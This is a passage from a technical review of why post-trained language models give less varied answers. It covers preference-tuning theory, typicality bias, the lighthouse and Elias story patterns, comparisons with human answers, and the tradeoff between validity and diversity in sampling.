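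The RL-Zero models may have kept their diversity partly because training changed them little. The base model solved 56 per cent of the GSM8K problems at the first attempt, the RL-Zero models between 50 and 61 per cent, and the final Think model 93 per cent. A judge model rated the RL-Zero stories above the base model's only about half the time.

Decoding can't explain the differences by itself, because every checkpoint had the same settings. With its recommended settings, the base model would have had an average distance of 0.37 instead of 0.32, a small change compared with the losses in the table. However, a temperature of 0.6 sharpens every distribution, so the percentages might differ under plain sampling.

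The researchers also tested whether the Think models' answers were less varied because the models reasoned first. They suppressed the reasoning and concluded that this never restored diversity. Their scores support that conclusion for most tasks, but not for summaries. Without the reasoning, the final Think model's distance rose from 0.16 to 0.32 on summaries of Reddit posts, close to the base model's 0.35, and roughly doubled on both sets of news articles. The quality of the summaries also fell sharply, so some of the regained variety may come from bad summaries. The reasoning-first format therefore seems to affect diversity on some tasks, but most of the loss remains without it.

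### More words and fewer meanings

The average embedding distance fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in the final Think model and 0.11 in the final Instruct model. The Vendi score, which measures the effective number of different answers among the 16, fell from about 3.4 to 1.8. But lexical diversity, measured by EAD (the share of different n-grams, adjusted for length), was higher in the final models than in the base model on ten of the 15 tasks in both lineages.

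The contrast was greatest in stories. From the base model to the final Think model, EAD rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20 and the effective number of stories fell from 6.9 to 2.6. A judge model nevertheless chose the final model's stories in 97 per cent of comparisons. A reader who saw only one story from each model would probably notice the improvement in quality but could not detect the loss of variety.

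The rise in EAD does not necessarily mean that the later models worded the same idea in more ways, because EAD pools all the n-grams in the 16 texts and so is also low when a model repeats itself within each story. The base model's EAD for stories was 0.23 at the low temperature and 0.36 at its recommended settings, which suggests that the low temperature caused some of the repetition.

Embedding distance can also fall while answers still contradict one another. On PRISM, a set of prompts that includes contested topics, Karouzos and colleagues used a contradiction score that is above 1 when answers contradict one another more than they agree. The score was 1.09 for the base model, 1.04 for the final Think model and 0.95 for the final Instruct model. The Think models' answers had become much more alike but still contradicted one another, and the researchers could not tell whether this reflected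 a range of opinions or incoherence.

### Errors removed and answers lost

A base model's answers vary partly because many of them are wrong, and losing that variety is an improvement. Karouzos and colleagues separated this loss from real narrowing by measuring the embedding distance on tasks with checkable answers, first among all 16 answers and then among only the correct ones. The last column below is the drop in distance among correct answers divided by the drop among all answers.

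| Task | All answers, base → Instruct | Correct answers, base → Instruct | Share of drop that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following precise instructions (IFEval) | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |
| Programs (HumanEval) | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |

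Nearly all of the variety lost on HumanEval was among wrong programs, while on IFEval the correct answers themselves became much more alike. The paper's summary puts the share of the loss among correct answers at 83 per cent for IFEval, 57 to 64 per cent for mathematics and less than 10 per cent for HumanEval. These figures roughly match the average scores in the table, but the summary's figure of 38 per cent for MBPP does not.

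The split is less exact than these percentages make it look. The second measurement needs at least two correct answers to a prompt, so it covers mostly easy problems for a weak model but includes hard ones for a strong model. The HumanEval result is especially uncertain, because the paper gives the base model's accuracy as 1.6 per cent in one place and 18 per cent in another. Stories and opinions have no such split, because no test can determine whether an answer is correct.

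### What preference tuning aims for

The Olmo results show where variety fell but not why preference tuning should reduce it. Part of the explanation lies in the objective. As Song (2026), in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, sets it out, developers want a model π that earns a high average reward *r* for its answers while staying close to a reference model, usually the model as it was before this stage. For a single prompt, the objective is

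$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

The second sum is the KL divergence from the reference model, and β sets how heavily it counts. To find the best π, combine the two sums under one logarithm:

$$J(\pi)=-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

The denominator does not add up to 1 over all answers. Dividing it by its total, *Z*, turns it into a probability distribution:

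$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The objective then becomes

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term is the same for every π, and the divergence is zero only when π equals π*. The best possible model therefore multiplies each reference probability by exp(reward/β). DPO has the same optimum in theory.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves the same formula and concludes that the KL penalty prevents mode collapse, because the probability of any answer the reference model can produce stays above zero. This guarantee is very weak. Suppose two answers are equally probable under the reference model, one earns a reward of 1 and the other 0, and β is 0.1. The tuned model makes the first answer *e*¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as probable as the second. A sample of a few hundred answers would almost never include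 the second one.

If two answers earn the same reward, however, the exponential factor is the same for both, and tuning leaves the ratio of their probabilities unchanged. An ideal reward that was equal for all good answers would therefore not narrow the choice among them.

### Targets with a single peak

Preserving the ratio doesn't help diversity much if the ratio was lopsided to begin with. Suppose that, before tuning, a model solves a problem by one method 9 per cent of the time, by a second method 0.1 per cent of the time, and otherwise fails. Both methods earn a reward of 1, failures earn 0, and β is 0.1. At the optimum, the model uses the first method 98.9 per cent of the time and the second 1.1 per cent. Nearly all of the probability that was on failures has moved to the method that was already more common.

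GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that this is the usual situation. When the penalty is weak and correct answers earn equal rewards, the target distribution is itself concentrated, so a perfect training run would produce a collapsed model.

Their analysis contradicts a common explanation, which blames the direction of the KL divergence. Preference tuning measures the divergence from the tuned model to the reference model, called the reverse KL, and many researchers say this direction favours a single peak. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, accept that explanation and propose a training method that approximates the opposite direction. On hard optimisation problems, the new method scored 43.9 per cent for solution quality, compared with 40.1 per cent for the standard method. More exploration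 should lead to better solutions, but the score does not measure variety, so it is indirect evidence about the cause of collapse.

GX-Chen and colleagues found that either direction of the KL penalty can give a concentrated target distribution, because the target also depends on the reward, the reference model and the strength of the penalty. They propose changing the objective to give the target several peaks. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) goes further and attributes the pressure towards concentration to maximising average reward, which the KL penalty only opposes.

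On that last account, reinforcement learning without any KL penalty should cause the worst collapse. The Olmo 3 Think models had no such penalty in their reinforcement learning stage, yet diversity rose slightly. The theory describes where training would end if it continued to its optimum, so these results don't refute it, but they suggest that the optimum is a poor guide to how much variety a real training run removes.

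### Typicality bias

The optimum looks different if the people who rate the answers prefer familiar text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that they do, for reasons that psychologists have studied for decades. People tend to like what they have met before, and they tend to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. If *r*₀ is the real usefulness of an answer and α is the strength of the preference for typical text, the reward becomes

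$$r(y)=r_0(y)+\alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

The reference probability serves as the measure of typicality, since likelihood training makes common text probable. Inserting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives

$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r_0(y)/\beta}\,e^{(\alpha/\beta)\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\,e^{r_0(y)/\beta}$$

Among equally useful answers, tuning now raises the reference model's probabilities to a power greater than 1. If α is twice β, the power is 3. Suppose the reference model gives "start", "begin" and "commence" probabilities of 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15. Cubing these and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives 0.92, 0.07 and 0.01, and the effective number of words falls from 2.2 to 1.2. Sampling from the reference model at a temperature of one third would have the same effect, but here the sharpening is part of the tuned model,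 so it remains even with plain sampling.

To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers, where both answers in a pair had the same prompt and the same correctness rating. The answer to which a base model assigned a higher probability was rated more helpful more often than not. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, with standard errors of 0.07. An answer's chance of getting the higher helpfulness rating rose by 17 to 19 percentage points as the difference in typicality went from one standard deviation below zero to one above.

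This is good evidence that raters favour answers to which base models assign high probability, but weaker evidence that they favour typicality for its own sake. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, organisation or completeness, and a clearer answer may be both more probable and more helpful. The same problem affects a second test, in which five base models gave the preferred answer a higher probability in 52 to 62 per cent of pairs from four datasets. In one of those datasets, the preferences came from GPT-4, not people.

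The size of the effect is even less certain. The formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, but the regression used the average per token. For an answer of 200 tokens, a coefficient of 0.57 on the average equals 0.57/200, or about 0.003, on the total. With β at 0.1, the power would then be 1.03, which would hardly change the choice of synonym, whereas putting 0.57 directly into the formula would give 6.7. The regression therefore supports the direction of the bias but does not show that it is strong enough to cause the collapse.

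If raters are biased toward conventional answers, collecting more ratings will not remove the bias. Skobelev and colleagues point out that even a perfect estimate of what raters prefer would include it.

### Asking for several answers at once

If tuning has made the most typical answer dominant, a different request might still bring out the others. In a method they call verbalized sampling, Zhang and colleagues asked models for five responces together with their probabilities. A request for one joke about coffee gets the most typical joke, and in their example all five attempts produced the same pun about a mugging. But the most typical reply to a request for five jokes is a list of different ones.

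They tested about ten models from 2025, including versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude, on 100 prompts each for poems, stories and jokes. The table gives average semantic diversity, on a scale from 0 to 100, for the same total number of responses.

| Task | One response per request | List of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
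| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

Human ratings of diversity put the three methods in the same order for every task. The researchers report that the method recovered 66.8 per cent of the base model's diversity. This result qualifies the claim by Karouzos and colleagues that changes at generation time alone cannot solve the problem, because they sampled each answer separately and did not ask for several at once.

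Between 59 and 89 per cent of the gain in the table came simply from asking for a list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found no consistent benefit from the probabilities. On simple questions with many correct answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8 per cent of them with an ordinary prompt for up to 100 answers and 87.2 per cent with a verbalized version of that prompt. A small Llama model covered 92.4 and 93.8 per cent.

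A list also differs from a set of independent samples, because the model conditions each joke on the earlier ones and can avoid repeating them. More importantly, the method's success does not show that typicality bias caused the collapse, because a model narrowed by two similar teachers might also be able to produce many jokes but give the same one each time it is asked for a single joke.

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) found the same gap between knowledge and behaviour in a simple task, choosing evenly among several options. Models gave the same option in more than 94 per cent of calls. For some prompts, the favoured option's raw score was more than 14 nats above the alternative's, which means odds of over a million to one. Even a temperature of 2 would leave odds of about 1,100 to one. The study attributes this failure to instruction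 tuning rather than missing knowledge.

### Weighing data against method

The most direct evidence for the role of fine-tuning data comes from the recurring stories about a man called Elias and a lighthouse. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced them to 3,053 stories in the post-training data of one open model. Preference tuning may strengthen such a pattern, but in this case it came from the data.

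The Olmo comparison supports the same explanation less directly. Karouzos and colleagues advise developers who value diversity to take example answers from several teacher models rather than one or two. The advice is reasonable, but the experiment did not isolate the number of teachers. The two fine-tuning datasets also differed in content and in whether the examples included reasoning, and the two rounds of training started from different models. A test of the advice would start from one base model and change only the number of teachers.

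Part of the narrowing may come from the chat template, the fixed set of markers that a chat program puts around each message to show who is speaking. Yun and colleagues (2025) reported that such templates themselves reduce diversity. One possible reason is that the markers appear throughout fine-tuning, so the model learns to associate them with the narrow style of answer taught at that stage. The Olmo experiment removed the reasoning from the output but did not vary the template, so it does not show how much of the loss would disappear without the template.

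Both full lineages ended with about a third of the base model's diversity, and Karouzos and colleagues infer that the data determine when diversity is lost but not how much remains. Two lineages are limited evidence for this, and these two are closely related, since the Instruct models descend from the fine-tuned Think model and their DPO data used the same pool of prompts. Models of other sizes, or from developers with other data, might keep a different share of their diversity.

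The base model is also an imperfect standard because its variety includes mistakes and poor writing. The study collected no human answers to the same prompts, so nobody can say how far a model that has lost 62 per cent of its base model's diversity is from the variety of human answers.

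## How uniform the output of current language models is

Most people see only finished chat models, which have gone through every training stage. Surveys of these models seldom show which stage narrowed the answers, but they cover dozens of models from different companies, and some surveys include human answers to the same requests.

### Sameness within and between models

The best-known survey is *Artificial Hivemind* by Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025). They took 100 open-ended requests that people had typed into a chatbot, such as one asking for a motto for a social media page about wealth and self-help. They sampled 50 answers to each request from more than 70 models, at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9, and reported 25 models in detail, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. They measured the cosine similarity between the answers' embeddings.

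In 79 per cent of model-request pairs, the model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Answers from different models were also alike, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen produced the same motto: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

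Answers to unrelated requests are a weak baseline, because any two answers to the same request share a subject, a format and much of their vocabulary. Jiang and colleagues call the figure only a reference for the scale. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, looked in the same data for pairs of answers that responded to one request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was already 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20 and 32 per cent of them exceeded 0.8, depending on how the researchers separated the ideas.

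In a test with min-p sampling, the original survey reported that 61 per cent of similarity scores were above 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that a real effect remains, at two to three times the rate for different ideas. That ratio is rough because the 61 per cent seems to be a share of averages over whole sets of answers, not of single pairs, and a set with an average above 0.8 can contain many pairs below it.

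A count of ideas is easier to interpret. Jiang and colleagues reported that models' metaphors about time fell into two groups, rivers and weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues gave nearly the same request to 15 mostly newer models, up to Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and had a language model label what each answer compared time to. They labeled 2,150 answers by 43 models from the original study in the same way. An answer could contain several comparisons.

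| Time compared to | 15 mostly newer models | 43 models from the original study |
|---|---|---|
| A river | 80.5% | 90.2% |
| A thief or pickpocket | 16.4% | 4.5% |
| A weaver | 13.6% | 3.3% |

The answers therefore had one dominant idea and many rare ones. Among the newer answers that offered a single metaphor, 85 per cent used the river, so two picked at random would both be about rivers at least 72 per cent of the time. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics Schaeffer and colleagues tried. But over all 12, the average similarity within a model was 0.805, about the same as in the older survey, so the newer models' answers are not clearly more varied.

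Models still differ somewhat in how they answer. When Jiang and colleagues picked out the 50 most similar answers to each request, these came from about eight of the 25 models on average. If the choice of model made no difference, 50 answers drawn at random would come from about 22 models.

Neither study shows how often people would choose the river, a common metaphor for time since antiquity. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with paid online participants, but discarded the results because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

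### Comparison with human answers

Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) avoided that problem in *NoveltyBench* by answering some of the requests themselves. They tested 20 models, mostly from 2024, on 1,100 requests and drew ten answers to each at a temperature of 1. A classifier grouped two answers together if someone who had read one would gain little from reading the other. It agreed with human labels on 79 per cent of 100 test pairs (an appendix gives 71 per cent), so small differences between models mean little. A separate usefulness score, out of 10, counts an answer's quality only if it differs from earlier ones, and gives later answers less weight.

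| Model | Different answers out of 10 | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4o | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.2 | 3.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.7 | 2.8 |

A model that gave one perfect answer ten times would score 2.2 for usefulness, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored only slightly higher. Smaller models usually varied more than larger ones from the same family, but some of this variety added little usefulness. Llama 3.2 1B gave the largest number of distinct answers of all 20 models, yet it scored lower for usefulness than Llama 3.1 8B.

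For comparison, eight of the researchers each answered 100 of the requests, and as a group their answers varied more than those of most of the models. When asked to name a dappled-grey filly living in the mountains, they suggested Jumpy, Maximus, Oolong, Winter, Teazle, Tony, Monte and Greg. GPT-4o's five answers were Silver Mist (three times, in two spellings), Luna Cascade and Luna Mist. The eight people also named eight different cars as the best to buy in 2023, while all five of GPT-4o's answers recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid.

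All eight worked or studied at the same university, so Zhang and colleagues expect the wider public to vary more. But the eight knew they were writing for a test of variety, which may have encouraged unusual answers. The test also compares a group of people with a single model. One person asked eight times about the best car would probably name the same car each time. Whether a model should do the same depends on whether its users want consistent advice or a cross-section of opinion.

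### Recurring names and phrases

Counts of single words provide some of the clearest evidence of sameness. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) asked four models for 5,000 stories each, with requests as open as "Write a story." The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a seven-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3. Of the 20,000 stories, 88.3 per cent contained at least one of 11 words. The table shows the five most common of these words. Its last three columns give uses per million words in these stories, in 2,700 recent novels and in the stories that Olmo 3's developers used after pre-training.

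| Word | Share of model stories | Model stories | Novels | Olmo 3's training stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lighthouse | 51.2% | 3,005 | 5.5 | 10.1 |
| keeper | 48.1% | 1,495 | 7.2 | 10.0 |
| Elias | 26.5% | 2,428 | 2.7 | 52.7 |
| Mara | 16.7% | 5,200 | 3.9 | 21.7 |
| Elara | 13.1% | 1,221 | 0.0 | 108 |

Hamilton and Mimno looked for the source in Olmo 3's public training data. Of the 78,958 stories they found in the data for fine-tuning and later stages, 3,053, or just under 4 per cent, contained at least one of the 11 words. The share was 3.0 per cent in supervised fine-tuning, 8.0 per cent in DPO and 10.9 per cent in reinforcement learning. Some of the 3,053 stories may not be lighthouse stories, because the 11 words include ordinary ones such as "baker" and "mayor".

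A model that reproduced the proportions in these data would use the words in about 4 per cent of its stories. Hamilton and Mimno suspect that preference tuning steered the models away from the other stories, many of which contained copyrighted characters or adult content. They did not test this, and nobody has retrained the model without the 3,053 stories to see whether Elias disappears. The 4 per cent figure may also be the wrong comparison. Many training stories probably answer requests for particular characters or plots, while the prompts in the experiment allowed any story. If lighthouse stories are common among the training answers to such open requests, ordinary likelihood training could produce much of the pattern. The tracing shows which documents Olmo 3 could have learned the pattern from, but not why the pattern became dominant.

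Models still favour a small set of names when the request is more specific. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* examines stories that 20 model versions, mostly small ones, wrote in four languages around five given images or words. On average, two characters in a model's stories had a 7.3 per cent chance of sharing a name, about the same as if each name were picked at random from a list of 14. The chance was 3.8 per cent for GPT-5.4 Nano and 18.8 per cent for Gemini Flash Lite. In the French stories, 16.6 per cent of characters were called Leo, compared with 0.7 per cent of babies in the French birth register. Birth registers are only a rough baseline, since novelists don't choose names as parents do.

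Telling each model to avoid its 20 most frequent names cut the rate to about 1.6 per cent, but the models then repeated other names. Gemma, for instance, used "Hemlock" 44 times. The share of English names found in a register of real names fell from 52 to 20 per cent, which means that much of the new variety came from invented names.

Paech, Roush and colleagues (*Antislop*, 2025) looked for over-used phrases as well as names. They generated 2,000 pieces of creative writing with each model and divided the frequency of every word and phrase by its frequency in human text. For Gemma 3 12B, the ratio was 85,513 for "Elara", 2,882 for "shimmered" and 1,192 for "heart hammered ribs" (the researchers had removed the small words). Sentences of the form "It's not X, it's Y" were up to 6.3 times as common as in human writing.

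The huge ratio for "Elara" comes partly from dividing by a number close to zero. The ratios for single words are also somewhat inflated, because the human word frequencies come from general text, where words like "shimmer" are rare. The ratios for phrases are better evidence, since Paech and colleagues used stories from Reddit and out-of-copyright books as the human baseline for those.

### Varied words and uniform content

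Models that repeat names and ideas can still use more varied words than people do. *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* (Guo, Shang and Clavel, 2024) compared six models from 2023 and 2024, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, on five tasks with 10,000 examples each. It scored the variety of words, sentence structures and meanings across each whole set of outputs, with higher scores for more variety. Each cell below gives the human score, followed by the range for the six models.

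| Task | Words | Sentence structure | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 59.0; 52.3–56.9 | 65.4; 52.6–58.1 | 44.9; 41.9–43.9 |
| News summaries | 59.0; 61.8–65.6 | 46.3; 33.9–56.9 | 47.3; 43.9–46.7 |
| Dialogue replies | 40.3; 40.7–50.5 | 72.0; 60.2–69.9 | 44.4; 45.3–46.7 |

In summaries, every model used more varied words than the human writers but expressed less varied meanings. In stories, every model scored below people on all three measures. The high scores for dialogue reflect the human text more than the models, because that text came from conversations scripted for learners of English. The models wrote only one output per prompt, so differences between the prompts kept the scores for meaning close together. Sampling at a temperature of 0.6 also put the models at a disadvantage.

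Individual essays by more recent models have richer vocabularies than essays by people. In *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?*, Kendro, Maloney and Jarvis (2025) gave the same essay question to 240 people, half of them native speakers of English, and 30 times to each of four ChatGPT models, from 3.5 to 4.5. The models scored higher on all six measures of lexical diversity. The difference between people and models accounted for 57 per cent of the variation in the type-token ratio averaged over 50-word stretches, a measure that does not depend on essay length. Two of the newer models, o4-mini and GPT-4.5, scored highest on this measure. Some participants, who came from an online panel, may have secretly used a chatbot, which would have made the gap look smaller than it is.

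Kendro and colleagues scored each essay separately, so their results do not show whether a model's 30 essays made the same points.

*Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (Clark, Martin and Mahowald, 2026) covers the most recent models of any of these studies, including Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. The researchers collected chats, programming sessions and essays from nine recent models, and compared the essays with 2,934 by students who had the same assignments. All nine models used rare word combinations more often than people did. One example is "reader-patience budget", three nouns that replace a longer explanation. The researchers took their reference text from the same collections as the human baseline, which may exaggerate the gap between models and people.

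Current language models evidently don't always choose the safest wording. Clark and colleagues suggest that training on mathematics and programming rewards compressed language, and within the Olmo family, wording became more unusual from the base model to the reasoning model. But they didn't measure whether repeated answers differed, and a model can use an unusual phrase habitually. In one programming session, Claude Opus 5 used the same odd expression four times.

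Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing their requests for metaphors diversified the wording more than the ideas. Telling the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery raised the effective number of directions in which the embeddings varied from 44 to 120. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which was not statistically significant. The most common idea fell from 48 to about 35 per cent of the answers that the labelling model could classify. However, the share of answers it could not classify roughly doubled, so the count of ideas may have missed some new ones.

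### Hidden settings

The results of these surveys also depend on the decoding rule. Jiang and colleagues sampled with a top-p of 0.9, which discards the less likely words, so their survey probably overstates how uniform the models' own distributions are, by an unknown amount.

Zhang and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1 and did not mention truncation. For models that researchers can run themselves, such as Llama and Gemma, this means sampling from the model's unaltered distribution, so the repetition must come from training.

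Results from hosted models are harder to interpret because the company may add a system prompt (standing instructions that users do not see) and may change the sampling settings or the model itself without notice. Results from a developer interface may therefore differ from what people see in the chat product of the same name. Kendro and colleagues left ChatGPT's temperature at its default. Schaeffer and colleagues could not use the same settings for every company's models because Anthropic advises against setting temperature and top-p together. Two of their 15 models were also no longer available when they repeated part of the experiment.

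### People who write with a model

If many people take ideas from the same model, their work can become more alike. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) gave some writers access to story ideas from a language model. Readers rated these writers' stories as more creative, better written and more enjoyable, with the largest gains among the less creative writers. But stories that drew on the model's ideas were more similar to one another than stories people wrote alone.

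A model can improve each story while making the stories more alike, because each writer sees only one story. Suppose a model suggests a lighthouse half the time, as in Hamilton and Mimno's sample, and every writer accepts the suggestion. The lighthouse may improve each story that has one, but in about a quarter of all pairs of stories, both will contain one. Switching to another company's model would help only a little if that model also favours lighthouses.

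Diversity also depends on the kind of model. Padmakumar and He (2024), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, had people write essays alone, with the base model GPT-3, or with InstructGPT, a version that OpenAI had tuned on human feedback. Only InstructGPT significantly reduced diversity. The loss came mainly from the model's contributions, while the text people wrote themselves stayed as varied. This agrees with the evidence that much of the narrowing happens after the base model is trained. However, both models are now old, and people today often ask a chatbot for a whole draft instead of accepting suggestions as they type.

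Kendro and colleagues cite two later studies. In Kim and Chon (2025), people who used a model wrote longer texts with more varied words. Bao and colleagues (2025) compared research abstracts from before and after such tools became available, and found that those of native and non-native English speakers became more alike in the complexity of their vocabulary. Other changes in academic writing between the two periods may have contributed. The convergence may also benefit non-native speakers, since it reduces a difference in fluency without necessarily making their research more alike.

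## What more diversity costs in accuracy

Raising the temperature makes a chatbot's answers more varied, but it also adds mistakes. The number of added mistakes depends on how the model distributes probability among the less likely words.

Suppose that three valid next words have probabilities of 0.90, 0.06 and 0.03, and that 10,000 invalid words share the remaining 0.01 equally, so each has a probability of one millionth. A temperature of 2 replaces every probability with its square root and then rescales the results. Before rescaling, the most likely word goes from 0.90 to about 0.95, while the invalid words together go from 0.01 to 10, because the square root of one millionth is one thousandth. The last column below gives the exponential of the entropy over the valid words only, which is another way to count effective choices.

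| Temperature | Valid words | Invalid words together | Effective number of valid words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90%, 6%, 3% | 1% | 1.4 |
| 1.2 | 79%, 8%, 5% | 9% | 1.6 |
| 1.5 | 43%, 7%, 4% | 46% | 1.9 |
| 2 | 8%, 2%, 2% | 88% | 2.3 |

The chance of an invalid word grows with the length of the text. After ten such choices in a row, 90 per cent of texts contain no invalid word at a temperature of 1, compared with 41 per cent at 1.2 and 0.2 per cent at 1.5.

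A decoder could avoid this loss of accuracy if it were given the number of valid words. It would keep only the top three and could then raise the temperature to any value.

### Faults of ranking and faults of shape

Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, studied which properties of a model's probabilities make variety so expensive. They define validity as the share of the model's probability that falls on the set *V* of valid outputs, and diversity as the effective number of valid outputs divided by the number that exist:

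$$\mathrm{Val}(p)=\sum_{y\in V}p(y),\qquad \mathrm{Div}(p)=\frac{e^{H(\tilde p)}}{|V|}$$

Here *p̃* is the model's distribution over valid outputs only, rescaled to add up to 1, and *H* is its entropy. In the example above, the validity at a temperature of 1 is 0.99 and the diversity is 1.4/3, or 0.48.

A model can rank an invalid word above a valid one, in which case no cutoff can keep all the valid words and exclude all the invalid ones. A model can also rank every valid word above every invalid one but have a badly shaped distribution, with nearly all the probability on one or two valid words. The three-word example has only the second fault.

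To test a model's ranking of possible next words, the researchers forced it to continue a text with each of many candidates, let it finish by always choosing its top-ranked candidate, and had a judge model score the result. In one story, after "In", the word fragment ranked 507th led to "Inebriated by the scent of rain on hot asphalt", which scored 10 out of 10. The fragment ranked 508th was in Chinese and scored 5. "Darth", ranked about 35,000th, led to a good story about Darth Vader's castle. Top-k, top-p and min-p all keep the top of the ranking and discard the rest, so they could not keep "Darth" without also keeping thousands of bad candidates.

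The judge's errors probably exaggerate this mixing. It agreed with human labels on 81 per cent of 100 texts, and wrong labels would put some "invalid" words among the valid ones even if the model's ranking were perfect. The threshold for validity was also strict, at a score of 9. A fluent story that began "Inedible, the clock on the wall began to tick backwards" scored 8 and counted as invalid.

Small losses at each step compound over a whole text. Suppose that at each of 20 steps, any cutoff that leaves less than 5 per cent invalid words among those it admits also discards a fifth of the valid continuations. To keep 90 per cent of texts valid, a decoder can use a looser cutoff at only two steps. It loses a fifth at each of the other 18, so it can produce only 0.8¹⁸, or about 2 per cent, of the valid texts. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Their proof assumes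 that the decoder chooses evenly among the words it keeps. Real samplers favour the more probable words, so a few improbable invalid ones do less harm than the theorem implies.

They prove a similar result for shape. Suppose that two words are valid at each step and that every word in the ranking has a tenth of the probability of the one above it. The valid words then have probabilities of 0.90 and 0.09, which gives a diversity of 0.68. After ten such steps, 90 per cent of texts are valid, but the diversity is 0.68¹⁰, or about 0.02. A stricter demand for validity requires a steeper ranking, and in the limit each step with two valid words halves the diversity.

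The experiments covered 14 models. Some used tasks with a known set of valid answers, such as naming a random US state or listing random digits, so the researchers could calculate validity and diversity exactly. They also tried a cutoff based on the true number of valid words at each step, without using information about which words were valid. For US states, this cutoff reached full validity and full diversity with Llama 3.1 8B. The model had therefore ranked the valid words first, and the ordinary rules had failed only because they put the cutoff in the wrong place. When the digits also had to meet a condition on their sum, even this cutoff fell short, which suggests that the ranking was wrong too.

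Larger models ranked words only slightly better. Across nine model sizes from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families, a strict cutoff could keep only a small share of the valid continuations, and that share did not rise steadily with size. These averages come from only three prompts and positions per model.

For open-ended requests, the researchers built an oracle filter. For the first two steps, it sampled only words the judge had marked as valid, and then the model continued normally. They tuned the temperature and cutoff of each ordinary rule to maximize diversity while keeping validity at 0.8 or higher.

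| Rule | Embedding diversity | Self-BLEU (lower is more varied) |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle filter | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| Top-k | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| Min-p | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| Top-p | 0.25 | 0.86 |
| No cutoff | 0.25 | 0.86 |

The result suggests that good openings exist far down the ranking and lead to different texts. But the embedding scores vary by 0.11 to 0.15 in either direction, which is more than the gap between the oracle and top-k. The filter is also only a diagnostic tool, because nobody could run a judge on thousands of candidates for every word.

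The definition of diversity assumes that all valid answers are equally good, so only a model that uses them equally often gets a perfect score. This assumption suits random digits but not ordinary prose. If writers choose "start", "begin" and "commence" with probabilities of 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15, their diversity is 0.85 for one such choice and only 0.20 for a text with ten. A model that imitated these writers perfectly would get the same low score, because the measure compares the model with equal use of every option rather than with human variety.

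### What human judges notice

People who rate one text at a time can see mistakes but not missing variety. Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang (2019), in *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation*, designed a score called HUSE to capture both. It is the classifier-based score that Holtzman and colleagues used to compare decoding rules. If human and machine texts are equally common, the chance that a text *y* is human is

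$$P(\text{human}\mid y)=\frac{p_{\text{human}}(y)}{p_{\text{human}}(y)+p_{\text{model}}(y)}$$

The best possible classifier therefore needs only two numbers per text, one of which comes from the model. To estimate the other, Hashimoto and colleagues asked 20 people how typical each sentence was. On Reddit comments, the average rating correlated at 0.92 with the logarithm of the sentence's actual frequency.

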